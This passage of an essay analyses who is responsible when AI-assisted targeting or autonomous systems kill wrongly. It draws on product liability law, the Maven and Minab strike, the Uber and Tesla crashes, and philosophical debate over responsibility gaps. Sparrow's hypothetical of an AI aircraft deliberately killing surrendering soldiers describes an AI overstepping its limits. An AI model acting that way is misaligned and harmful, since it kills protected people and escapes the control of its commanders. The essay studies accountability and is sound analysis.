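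The villagers meet every criterion. In one version of the story, sentries also judge them hostile and a commander approves the attack. In the other, the weapon fires by itself. The sensors work correctly in both versions, but whoever wrote the criteria chose signs that terrified civilians may show as readily as attackers.

Operators inherit many other choices.

| Design choice | What it means for the operator |
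|---|---|
| Where the threshold lies | How many civilian vehicles appear as targets |
| What the display leaves out | On the Vincennes, the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing |
| Whether a record shows its age | Without a date, a ten-year-old entry looks like last week's |
| How long a person has to object | There may be time to check another source, or only to press a button |
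| What happens if nobody answers | The weapon either holds fire or attacks |
| Where the system will work | A drone tested over desert may also launch over a town |

An army sometimes makes these choices instead of the manufacturer. It may write a time limit into the contract or lower the threshold after delivery, and it is then responsible for that setting. Investigators therefore need to know what the settings were on the day of the attack and who last changed them.

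### Defect, warning and foreseeable misuse

Product liability is the area of civil law that makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its design, like a drone that leaves the factory with a corrupted map file. It has a design defect if the design is unreasonably dangerous, in which case every copy has the same defect. A well-made product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn users about a danger.

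The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out two tests that Florida courts use for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and not using that design made the product unsafe.

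The risk-utility test is easier to apply to targeting software, which has no ordinary consumers. Suppose a program displays site records without their dates, and reading a date would take an officer two seconds. Reading the dates for all 13,500 American strikes in Iran would have added seven and a half hours of staff time. If the dates had led officers to recheck and cancel even one strike on a school, an alternative design that displayed them would have been well worth the delay.

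A manufacturer does not have to warn users of a danger that is obvious or that they already know about. The overconfidence of the experimental US Air Force program was not obvious to anyone who saw only its scores, so a developer who knew of such overconfidence would have to tell the buyer.

Manufacturers must also allow for foreseeable misuse, meaning predictable use that goes against the instructions. For example, a manual may tell officers to open the source of every record. If the manufacturer knows that each officer will review 120 targets an hour, it can predict that they will skip this step.

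### Why these claims rarely reach a weapons maker

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash sued the manufacturer. He argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the military contract required it to open outwards. The U.S. Supreme Court created the government contractor defence, which protects a company from lawsuits over a design the government chose if three conditions are met. The Court restated those conditions in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026).

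| Condition | How it might apply to targeting software |
|---|---|
| The government approved precise specifications | Probably met if officials required the disputed feature, but not if they asked only for a map of known sites |
| The equipment conformed to them | In doubt if the software was less accurate than the contract required |
| The supplier warned the government about the dangers | Not met if the company kept bad test results to itself |

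The defence does not usually cover standard commercial products or features that the contract does not specify. *Boyle* gives the example of an air conditioner. If the government specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet that requirement and still add any safety feature state law demands. Similarly, if a contract specifies how many site records a program must handle but says nothing about showing their age, the company is free to make the program show it.

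Image-recognition models make the first condition harder to apply. Officials can specify an accuracy rate, but not the visual features that a model will learn. If the model fails because the developer chose poor training pictures, the government never approved the choice that caused the failure. The developer could reply that officials tested the finished model and accepted it. Lower courts have tended to count a government review as approval if it was close, but not if it was a formality.

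Manufacturers can also be harder to sue when the harm occurs in combat. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for negligence, but excludes claims arising from the military's combatant activities in wartime. Some courts have used this exception to protect contractors as well. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of some of the victims sued the United States and companies involved in building Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992. It reasoned that the military owes no duty of care to the people it attacks in wartime, even by mistake, and that making the manufacturers pay would impose such a duty indirectly.

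*Hencely* weakens that reasoning. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military services company, set off a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people. The Army mainly blamed Fluor's poor supervision. Winston Hencely, a soldier injured in the attack, sued Fluor, but lower courts dismissed the case because his claim arose from combat activities under military command. In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them, six to three. It held that the exception does not itself cover contractors, and that federal law does not bar claims over conduct the government neither ordered nor authorised.

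People harmed by a design flaw that the military never requested now have a better argument. But Hencely was a soldier suing over the supervision of a worker. If a foreign civilian sued over a weapon that American forces chose to fire, a court could still treat the attack as the military's own decision and dismiss the claim.

Even if a court allowed such a case, the victims would have trouble proving it. They would need the model, its test results and a log of what it displayed. The government can ask judges to exclude military secrets, and a judge may dismiss a case that the parties cannot argue without them. Mako warns in an article for the Lieber Institute that the necessary evidence may be almost impossible to obtain when a weapon's architecture and training data are classified. In *Hencely*, Justice Samuel Alito objected in his dissent that Fluor might demand sensitive documents and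 question commanders in order to shift the blame to the military. A software company accused of causing a mistaken strike would have the same incentive.

### When a developer commits a crime

A developer who knowingly helps someone else commit a war crime can be an accomplice to it. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz, because he knew the SS was using it to kill people.

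Courts disagree about what an accomplice must know or intend. The Yugoslavia tribunal's case law requires only that the accused gave substantial help and knew it would assist the crime. Article 25 of the ICC's Rome Statute requires an accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Suppose an army uses a program to find and bomb families, and a developer who learns of this keeps updating the program because the contract is profitable. A court applying the tribunal's standard could convict him, but at the ICC he could argue that his purpose was to make money. The prosecutor might instead use another part of Article 25, which covers people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime while knowing that the group intends to commit it.

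Complicity, like command responsibility, requires that someone else has committed a crime. An officer who attacks civilians through an honest mistake has not committed one, so even a very careless developer cannot be that officer's accomplice.

A developer who causes the mistake on purpose uses innocent people to commit his crime, for example by training a program to label school buses as army trucks so that soldiers will destroy them. The Rome Statute treats him as a perpetrator, whether or not the soldiers are guilty.

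Most bad software does not result from such deliberate acts. Mako notes that programmers may say they could not have anticipated how a deep-learning system would fail in combat. This could be a defence to a claim of negligence, but an ICC prosecutor would have to prove much more than that the failure was foreseeable. National laws on negligent killing could apply to a careless developer, although the problems of secrecy would remain.

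### What a legal review can catch

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews of weapons.

Good reviewers could find the flaw in Pacholska's perimeter weapon without inspecting its code. They could ask who else might carry a blade, avoid the road and ignore a loudspeaker, then check whether farmers, deaf people or refugees would meet the criteria. They could reject the weapon, require different criteria or allow its use only where no civilians live. Reviewers can also reject a weapon whose error rate is too high, or one that cannot break off an attack when it should.

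A review before deployment cannot show whether a site record will still be accurate in five years. Its results also become less reliable when the developer retrains the model or the army moves the weapon to a country with different lorries. States should repeat the review after changes that affect which targets the weapon selects, but frequent software updates make this expensive.

Article 36 is also narrower than product liability in one respect. The ICRC's commentary says that a state need not foresee every possible misuse, because almost any weapon can be misused. Reviewers therefore concentrate on the expected use, and may approve a program on the assumption that officers will check each target, even if the unit that receives it has no time to do so. A more realistic review would test the software with the planned number of staff and targets.

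Some systems may avoid review. A program that only recommends targets might not count as a weapon, although it could still be a "means or method of warfare". The protocol does not set a standard review procedure or require states to publish their results. The government that wants the weapon also decides whether it is lawful, usually using test data from the company selling it. Mako proposes mandatory testing and certification before deployment, and higher confidence thresholds in complex or high-stakes settings.

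### Palantir and the data behind Maven

Palantir says it is not responsible for the data underlying Maven or for finding deficiencies in it. The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company sees no evidence that its software was at fault in Minab.

Palantir has a good argument that it is not responsible for the outdated record of the school site, since the Defense Intelligence Agency kept that record and Palantir had no inspectors in Iran. But a company that repackages official information can still be liable for errors in that information. In 1985 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against Jeppesen, a publisher of aviation charts, over a crash in which an aircraft hit a mountain in Alaska. Jeppesen had based its chart on a faulty government procedure. The court treated the chart as a product in its own right because Jeppesen had turned the government's text into a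 picture for pilots to rely on.

Maven also turns official records into a picture for officers to rely on. But Jeppesen sold its charts to pilots as complete, while the Pentagon supplied Maven's data and controlled how its own staff used the system.

The claim that Palantir had no duty to find flaws is harder to assess. Bloomberg found that some military personnel expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent information. If Palantir knew this, it should have told them that the software did not do so. If its sales staff encouraged that expectation, the company would bear more of the blame. There is no public evidence of either.

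After the strike, Palantir developed a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. This suggests such a check was technically possible, but not that the earlier contract required it. American courts generally do not accept a later improvement as proof that the original product was defective, because companies might then avoid making improvements. But plaintiffs can use the improvement to show that a safer design was feasible if the manufacturer denies that it was.

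On the public evidence, the intelligence agency was responsible for the wrong record, and the officers who approved the target were responsible for verifying it. Palantir was responsible for what its software showed the officers, including whether they could see the record's age. If nobody was assigned to look for old entries, whoever divided up the work is mainly at fault. That was probably the Pentagon, which bought the software, supplied the data and set the pace. The contract could change this assessment, but it is not public.

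### The Uber crash in Tempe

Road accidents provide better evidence of how designers and operators share fault, because investigators usually publish what the machine recorded. On 18 March 2018 an experimental self-driving Volvo operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

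The board found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article, describes the last seconds.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 to 1.5 | Changed Herzberg's label repeatedly and restarted its tracking each time, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path |
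| 1.5 | Treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Identified a moving bicycle on a collision course |
| 0.2 | Alerted the safety driver that it was slowing the car gradually |

Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause before emergency action so that the car would not brake hard for hazards that did not exist. They had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the automated system was in control.

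The effect of that one-second delay can be roughly calculated, ignoring the short time brakes need to take full effect. The car was travelling at 40 mph when it detected the danger. If it had braked at once, at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit Herzberg at about 10 mph. Braking equally hard a second later would have slowed it only to about 37 mph. With correct tracking from the start, the car could have stopped before reaching her.

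Uber had accepted a greater risk of missing real hazards in return for fewer false alarms, and it relied on the safety driver to catch what the system missed. She was looking down at a video on her phone, according to Fortune (2019). Less than five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

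The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicles.

Only the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, faced criminal charges. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. Vasquez is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone, since she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. But her guilt does not explain why only she was charged, because Uber had designed the pause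 and decided that one person was enough to compensate for it.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A civil jury divided the fault after a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, which controlled the steering and speed but required him to watch the road. He pressed the accelerator, overriding the system's 45 mph limit, and reached 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

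According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but gave no audible warning and did not brake. Tesla stated in its manual that Autopilot's steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let drivers use it on this two-lane county road. In three months, the car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for McGee's inattentive driving. He had already received one on the day of the crash. After a strikeout, he could restart Autopilot by stopping, shifting into Park and then back into Drive.

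Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee because everyone knows that distracted driving is dangerous. Judge Beth Bloom instead asked whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious, and decided that reasonable people could disagree. McGee had accepted that he was responsible for the car, but thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. According to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025), the judge held that his admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible. She dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go to trial.

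In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who was not a defendant in the case, 67%. It valued the harm to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and the harm to Angulo at $70 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla owed its third of the combined $129 million, or about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which it did not reduce by McGee's share, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

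Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The victims' side replied in September that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety. In November Tesla again blamed McGee's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). No ruling was known by 9 November.

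The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla, argues that the verdict penalises the company for leaving out features that were not standard in 2019. The plaintiffs said the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to monitor the driver, and braked for hazards outside its lane. Florida law judges a design by the technology available when the manufacturer made the product. The Chamber also warns that braking for hazards outside the lane would cause more false alarms, and that a car behind might then hit the Tesla. Uber's engineers introduced their pause for a similar reason.

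These objections are stronger for some features than for others. Tesla's software already applied a lower speed limit away from highways, so it could apparently distinguish types of road. Blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads would probably have been much easier than recognising every hazard beside the road. But it might not have prevented the crash, since the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee could still have accelerated and looked for his phone with Autopilot off. They also argued that Autopilot had made him complacent, however, and a driver who had to steer for himself might have been less willing to look away.

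### From the road to the battlefield

The jury found McGee twice as responsible as Tesla, but still made Tesla pay. The same reasoning could apply to a mistaken strike. If an officer failed to check a record and a company's poor design hid the record's age, both would be responsible.

The two road cases also suggest how to judge a maker's precautions. A rule in a manual offers little protection if the software lets users ignore it, so the software of a weapon approved only for desert use should block launches over a town unless someone with authority overrides the limit. A maker that receives records of misuse cannot easily claim that the misuse was unforeseeable. Tesla's records showed McGee's repeated inattention, and a targeting program's log could show that officers spend ten seconds on each approval. But the maker does not get that warning if the armed force keeps the log to itself.

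Other parts of the comparison are weaker. McGee bought a finished car, while an army can test a weapon, demand changes and train its own operators, so the army should bear more of the responsibility for known limits. A weapon is also supposed to destroy things, so a death does not suggest a defect in the way that a car driving into a pedestrian does. A design that worked well last month may also fail because the enemy has changed its camouflage. Finally, a court can order a company to pay a third of the damages for a death, but it cannot divide a designer's guilt for a war crime by percentage.

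Evidence would also be harder to obtain. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case had to find crash data themselves (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025), but a judge could order disclosure. After a strike, the armed force usually holds the logs, and no counterpart to the NTSB has the power to collect and publish them.

Mako suggests dividing responsibility among programmers, manufacturers and commanders according to the risks allocated to each, as product liability does. Immunity would limit how much this helped victims. Suppose a mistaken strike causes $10 million of harm, and a court finds an intelligence agency 50% responsible, the officers who approved the strike 35% and the software company 15%. If each pays only its own share, as Tesla did, and the contractor defence fails, the company owes $1.5 million. The US government would be responsible for the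 other $8.5 million, but an American court would not normally order it to pay for a mistake in combat.

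## The argument that nobody is responsible

A court can divide the cost of a mistaken strike between an agency, a group of officers and a software company only if each of them was at fault. Some philosophers argue that an autonomous weapon could kill people wrongfully without anyone being at fault. This would be a responsibility gap, a harm that it seems someone should answer for, even though it would be unfair to hold any person responsible.

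### Machines that keep learning

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. An instruction manual tells the buyer what a machine will do, so control passes from the manufacturer to the user, and responsibility passes with it. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects a candle to do that.

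A machine that keeps learning after it is sold does not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn. It also could not have removed all such errors in advance, because the lift learns by trial and error. A supervisor may be unable to step in if the machine acts too fast or has more information than she does. Matthias argues that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that statistic does not rule out errors or settle who is responsible for them.

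Matthias did not think people would give up such machines. He wanted law and moral practice to adapt to them.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a stricter conclusion about weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. The machine has not misidentified them. It kills them knowingly, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much, or to frighten other soldiers who are watching. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face one here. His argument has five premises and a conclusion:

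1. In a just war, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for a wrongful killing.
2. The designer is not responsible, because the machine's choices go beyond its design.
3. The commander is not responsible, because she could neither foresee nor control the choice.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

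Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He also considers a rule that would hold the commander responsible for whatever the machine does, but this would risk punishing her for something outside her control. The weapon would therefore be unfair either to its victims, if nobody answers for their deaths, or to the commander, if she has to.

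The killing in Sparrow's example is deliberate, which limits what his argument shows about mistakes. He accepts that a weapon may be like long-range artillery if it is autonomous only in the sense that it sometimes hits the wrong thing. An officer who fires a gun takes the risk that a shell will land off target, and she remains responsible if it does. A loitering munition that mistakes a lorry for a launcher seems to belong with artillery. Sparrow is mainly concerned with machines that have something like their own beliefs and goals, which no army has. Pacholska reports that many military experts regard even a weapon that can rewrite its own rules beyond a set framework as pure fantasy.

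But Sparrow adds that a version of the problem arises when a person makes the final decision but relies on software for the facts. His example is a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong and the pilot kills someone because of it, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in this position, and so is anyone who approves a target in Maven.

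### Whether the designer drops out

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing designers who were not negligent. The first is that they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets. The buyer then takes on the risk, so someone is still responsible. His more important reason is that a machine able to learn will make choices its designers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them, he argues, would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

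In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, the philosopher Michael Robillard objects that it is incoherent to describe a machine as making genuine decisions but bearing no responsibility for them. He argues that if a weapon really decides, it is responsible, and if it doesn't, its software only carries out decisions that people have already made.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is a partial answer. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes real choices but is too immature to be fully responsible for them, so something can fall between a tool and a responsible agent. It is much less plausible that current weapons do. People chose the radar signals that a Harpy attacks. Image-recognition models are a less simple case, because nobody decided that a particular bread van should count as a launcher, but people still chose the training pictures, the threshold and where the weapon would search. If they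 chose carelessly, they are to blame for the attack on the van. If they took every reasonable care, Robillard's objection shows only that their decisions led to the attack, not that they deserve blame for it.

### What the commander controls

Himmelreich (2019) argues that the case for a responsibility gap wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. He also takes steps towards a more general claim, that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. This moral claim is separate from the legal doctrine of command responsibility.

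The colonel with the loitering munition has some control over the harm it does, because she decides where to send it and can foresee what kind of mistake it makes and roughly how often. A mistaken attack is far more likely if she sends it over the town instead of the empty desert. Sparrow is right that her orders do not determine which vehicle it dives at, but it doesn't follow that she has no control over the harm. Matthias's point about statistics has the same weakness. The owner of a building can use a lift model's average failure rate to decide whether to install it in a hospital, even though she cannot use it to predict which lift will fail.

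In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use the comparison with child soldiers to argue against Sparrow. They say that Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible, along with his lieutenants, for the killings those children carried out. An adult who gives a dangerous tool to someone unable to use it properly is at least negligent, even if the recipient has some ability to choose. In their view, the same applies to a general who deploys a robot that is not competent to select targets.

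This leaves a harder case. Suppose engineers have tested a weapon thoroughly, it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, and the commander uses it only where the tests were valid. It then kills a family. The commander was not negligent in trusting it, so if anyone is to blame, it must be for some other reason.

Even if a commander cannot predict what a self-learning weapon will choose, that alone does not settle whether she should have used it. Miller, a philosopher who writes on the ethics of autonomous weapons, argues that unpredictability is not necessarily a barrier to using such a weapon under some restricted conditions. The commander can still limit what is within the weapon's reach.

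### Why punishing the machine does not help

Few critics defend the idea that the machine itself could be responsible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the difficulty with this idea the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and credits Sparrow with its fullest development. An army could destroy, restrain or damage a robot, but Sparrow thinks this is punishment only if the robot suffers, and suffers in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent.

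A robot that met this condition would have a moral claim on its owners much like a soldier's. Sending it to die would be as serious as sending a person, so armies would lose one of their main reasons for building it. The argument depends on the view that punishment involves suffering, so someone who thinks punishment is only a means of changing behaviour could reject it. But retraining a weapon after an attack would not give the victims' relatives anyone to hold responsible.

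### Setting a tolerable error rate

Simpson and Müller compare the carefully tested weapon to other engineered things that sometimes kill people. A bridge has a tolerance level, the degree of reliability its builders decide it must have after weighing cost, usefulness and danger. If a driver takes a seven-ton lorry over a bridge with a five-ton limit and it collapses, he is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, perhaps nobody is at fault, because making every bridge strong enough for such a flood would waste money needed elsewhere.

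Simpson and Müller suggest, as an illustration, that a robot might be allowed to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants. Regulators would set the limit, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions it covered. If they all did so, nobody would be to blame for the remaining civilian deaths. Simpson and Müller therefore accept a gap in blame but deny that it makes the weapon wrong to use.

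Civilians in the target country never agreed to this risk, so it is not enough for the weapon to reduce total deaths. Simpson and Müller explain why with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a one in 500,000 chance of dying. Without intervention, 40 of them will die on average.

| Policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Halve everyone's risk | 20 |
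| Cut the risk to one in 19 million for 19 million people, but raise it to one in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Remove the risk for 10 million people and halve it for the rest | 10 |

The middle policy saves more lives than the first, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the benefit of others. The last policy also spreads risk unequally, but it leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble the last policy, because soldiers who no longer have to fight would face no risk and enemy civilians would face less. They require that the weapons endanger those civilians less than an all-human army would, and as little as the technology allows.

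Simpson and Müller's first condition concerns each civilian's overall risk, so a weapon with a lower error rate fails it if the army also carries out many more attacks. They also take the war as given, but acknowledge that weapons that spare a country's own soldiers might make its leaders more willing to go to war. In that case, the right comparison for some civilians would be with peace.

Enforcing the limit would be difficult as well. Simpson and Müller compare the problem to a malaria drug that is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000, where a single bad reaction doesn't show that the drug has exceeded its limit. Similarly, a weapon that wrongly attacks civilians in exactly 1% of its attacks has about a 9% chance of doing so at least twice in its first 50. Regulators would need reliable records of many attacks to show that it had exceeded its limit, and armies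 seldom publish such records.

These are strong objections to introducing a particular weapon, but they do not support Sparrow's argument, because they concern whether anyone has kept the risk low enough, and people can answer for that.

### Whether someone must always be responsible

Sparrow defends his first premise by arguing that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that the victims' relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for the deaths and why they happened. He also argues, on practical grounds, that nobody could prosecute war crimes if it were impossible to identify those responsible.

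Critics have questioned the argument from respect. Artillery crews kill people they never see, and Simpson and Müller point out that most people are used to this and no longer regard it as a special insult. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, also argues that autonomous weapons convey the same attitude to enemy soldiers as accepted weapons do. But neither point addresses the relatives' demand for an explanation, which they want whatever weapon was used.

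Other philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps are new or always bad. Matthias's own paper describes a gap that arises with a remote-controlled vehicle. A technician on Earth steers the vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute delay and a sandstorm blocking the view, and it falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Daniel Tigard denies that the technology creates a gap, because people already have several ways of holding one another responsible, including blaming and demanding explanations. John Danaher accepts that gaps exist but thinks some may be welcome, because when every option wrongs somebody, leaving the choice to a machine can spare a person guilt or blame out of proportion to what they did.

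Danaher's argument might apply to a hospital that has to choose which of two patients gets the last ventilator. It is much less persuasive for targeting, because the army that would escape blame also decides whether to attack. It also does not fit most mistaken strikes, where the attackers could have avoided the harm by checking and so did not face a tragic choice.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that harm caused by AI leaves too many people responsible, not too few. He starts with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to call it bad luck and walk away. He owes the parents an explanation, even if he can only say that he took care and could not stop in time. According to Kiener, people must answer for a harm in this way, even if they were not at fault, when they caused or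 helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. When an autonomous vehicle kills someone, its engineers, testers and users may all meet both conditions, and perhaps its regulators too.

Kiener's account shows that "responsible" is ambiguous. If Sparrow's first premise means that someone must be able to answer for each wrongful killing, designers and commanders often can, and the premises that excuse them fail. If it means that someone must deserve punishment, the premise is too demanding, since a fair court would not punish a pilot who took every feasible precaution and was still deceived. Sparrow's best reply is that a weapon whose wrongful killings usually went unpunished would remove the deterrent against war crimes. That would be a serious objection to the machine in his example, but it is weaker against today's weapons, because a court can still try the people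 who use them recklessly.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose that armies try to close the gap with "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility beforehand for whatever an autonomous weapon does.

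Such a promise would give a minister or general a strong reason to demand good test results before signing. It would also partly answer Sparrow's worry about unfairness, because the person would have agreed to it. But consent cannot make someone guilty of a crime she did not commit. A general could reasonably promise to explain any wrongful attack in public and to resign over it, but not to go to prison for one she took every care to prevent. An army could also misuse the arrangement by choosing a junior officer to sign, which would create a moral crumple zone in advance.

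Kiener gives such declarations a different role. If dozens of people are answerable, it is impractical to question them all and arbitrary to pick one. If one of them comes forward, others can fairly direct their questions to her. On his account, she was already answerable, so her declaration doesn't create responsibility from nothing.

### Three things that look like a gap

Kiener points out that a responsibility gap exists only when nobody is responsible for something and somebody ought to be. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but that isn't a gap, because no one thinks anybody should be. Three other situations can look like a gap to a victim's family, but someone is at fault in each.

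Sometimes many people are each slightly at fault. The harm seems too great to blame on any one of their small failures, and each person can point to the others. But one person's fault does not reduce another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that it becomes harder to say who is responsible as systems become more complex. This difficulty does not mean that nobody is responsible.

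In other cases, someone is at fault but nobody can prove it. The records may be lost or secret, or they may show what a program displayed but not what the officer noticed. The missing launcher records from Flight 752, for example, left a gap in the evidence rather than a gap in responsibility.

In other cases, the evidence exists but the people with the power to act on it choose not to. The American military's decision not to court-martial anyone over Kunduz may be an example. A government in this position may find it convenient to blame the system rather than any individual.

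These problems need different remedies. Clearer duties help when fault is spread across many people, better records help when it is hard to prove, and an independent investigator or prosecutor helps when the armed force is unwilling to act. Only a true gap in responsibility would be a reason to forbid a weapon on Sparrow's grounds.

On the public evidence, the Minab strike does not show a true responsibility gap. The error apparently came from an outdated record, not from an unforeseeable choice by a machine, and people had a duty to keep such records current and to verify the target. Each office may have done all that anyone could reasonably expect of it, in which case the deaths would be more like those from the flooded bridge. But if the procedure let every office rely on the same old record, the people who designed it could have designed it differently.

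The idea that many people were each slightly at fault fits Minab much better. Those people may include whoever left the record unchanged, the officers who approved the target and the officials who cut the staff meant to protect civilians. But some of them may be more than slightly at fault. If an officer could easily have opened a recent image of a school playground and did not, her failure was not small.

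Outsiders cannot prove fault because they cannot see which version of the record each officer saw, but military investigators can probably find out. The individual failures have not yet been proved, but they may be provable.

It is also too early to say that nobody wants to pursue the matter. The administration rejected the United Nations mission's findings, but it could still discipline its own officers. If American files show that someone ignored a specific warning about the school and the military takes no action, Minab will be a case in which someone was at fault and nobody wanted to pursue it.

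Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, nobody can explain the harm to those it affects, and in a public accountability gap, officials cannot explain it to the public. In an active responsibility gap, people do not understand their duties well enough to prevent harm. Minab probably involved this last gap, even if several people also deserve blame, because someone who does not know that it is her job to check a record's age is unlikely to check it.

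### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners often say that attacks must remain under "meaningful human control", without agreeing on what that requires. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed one of the most detailed accounts. Like Matthias, they draw on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that responsibility requires a suitable kind of control. Matthias concluded that people lose control over learning machines, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to state what designers and armies must do to keep it.

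Their account has two conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. The second, *tracing*, requires its acts to be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. "System" here includes people and procedures as well as software. Neither condition requires someone to steer the weapon or watch it continuously.

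One way to test tracking is to change a relevant fact and see whether the system's behaviour changes. The presence of children is a decisive reason not to attack a building. If a barracks becomes a school and the target list stays the same, the system is responding to the record rather than the building. An outdated record can therefore prevent tracking even when the software works perfectly and every officer wants to spare children. An officer can restore tracking by checking a recent image and removing the target, because her check is part of the system.

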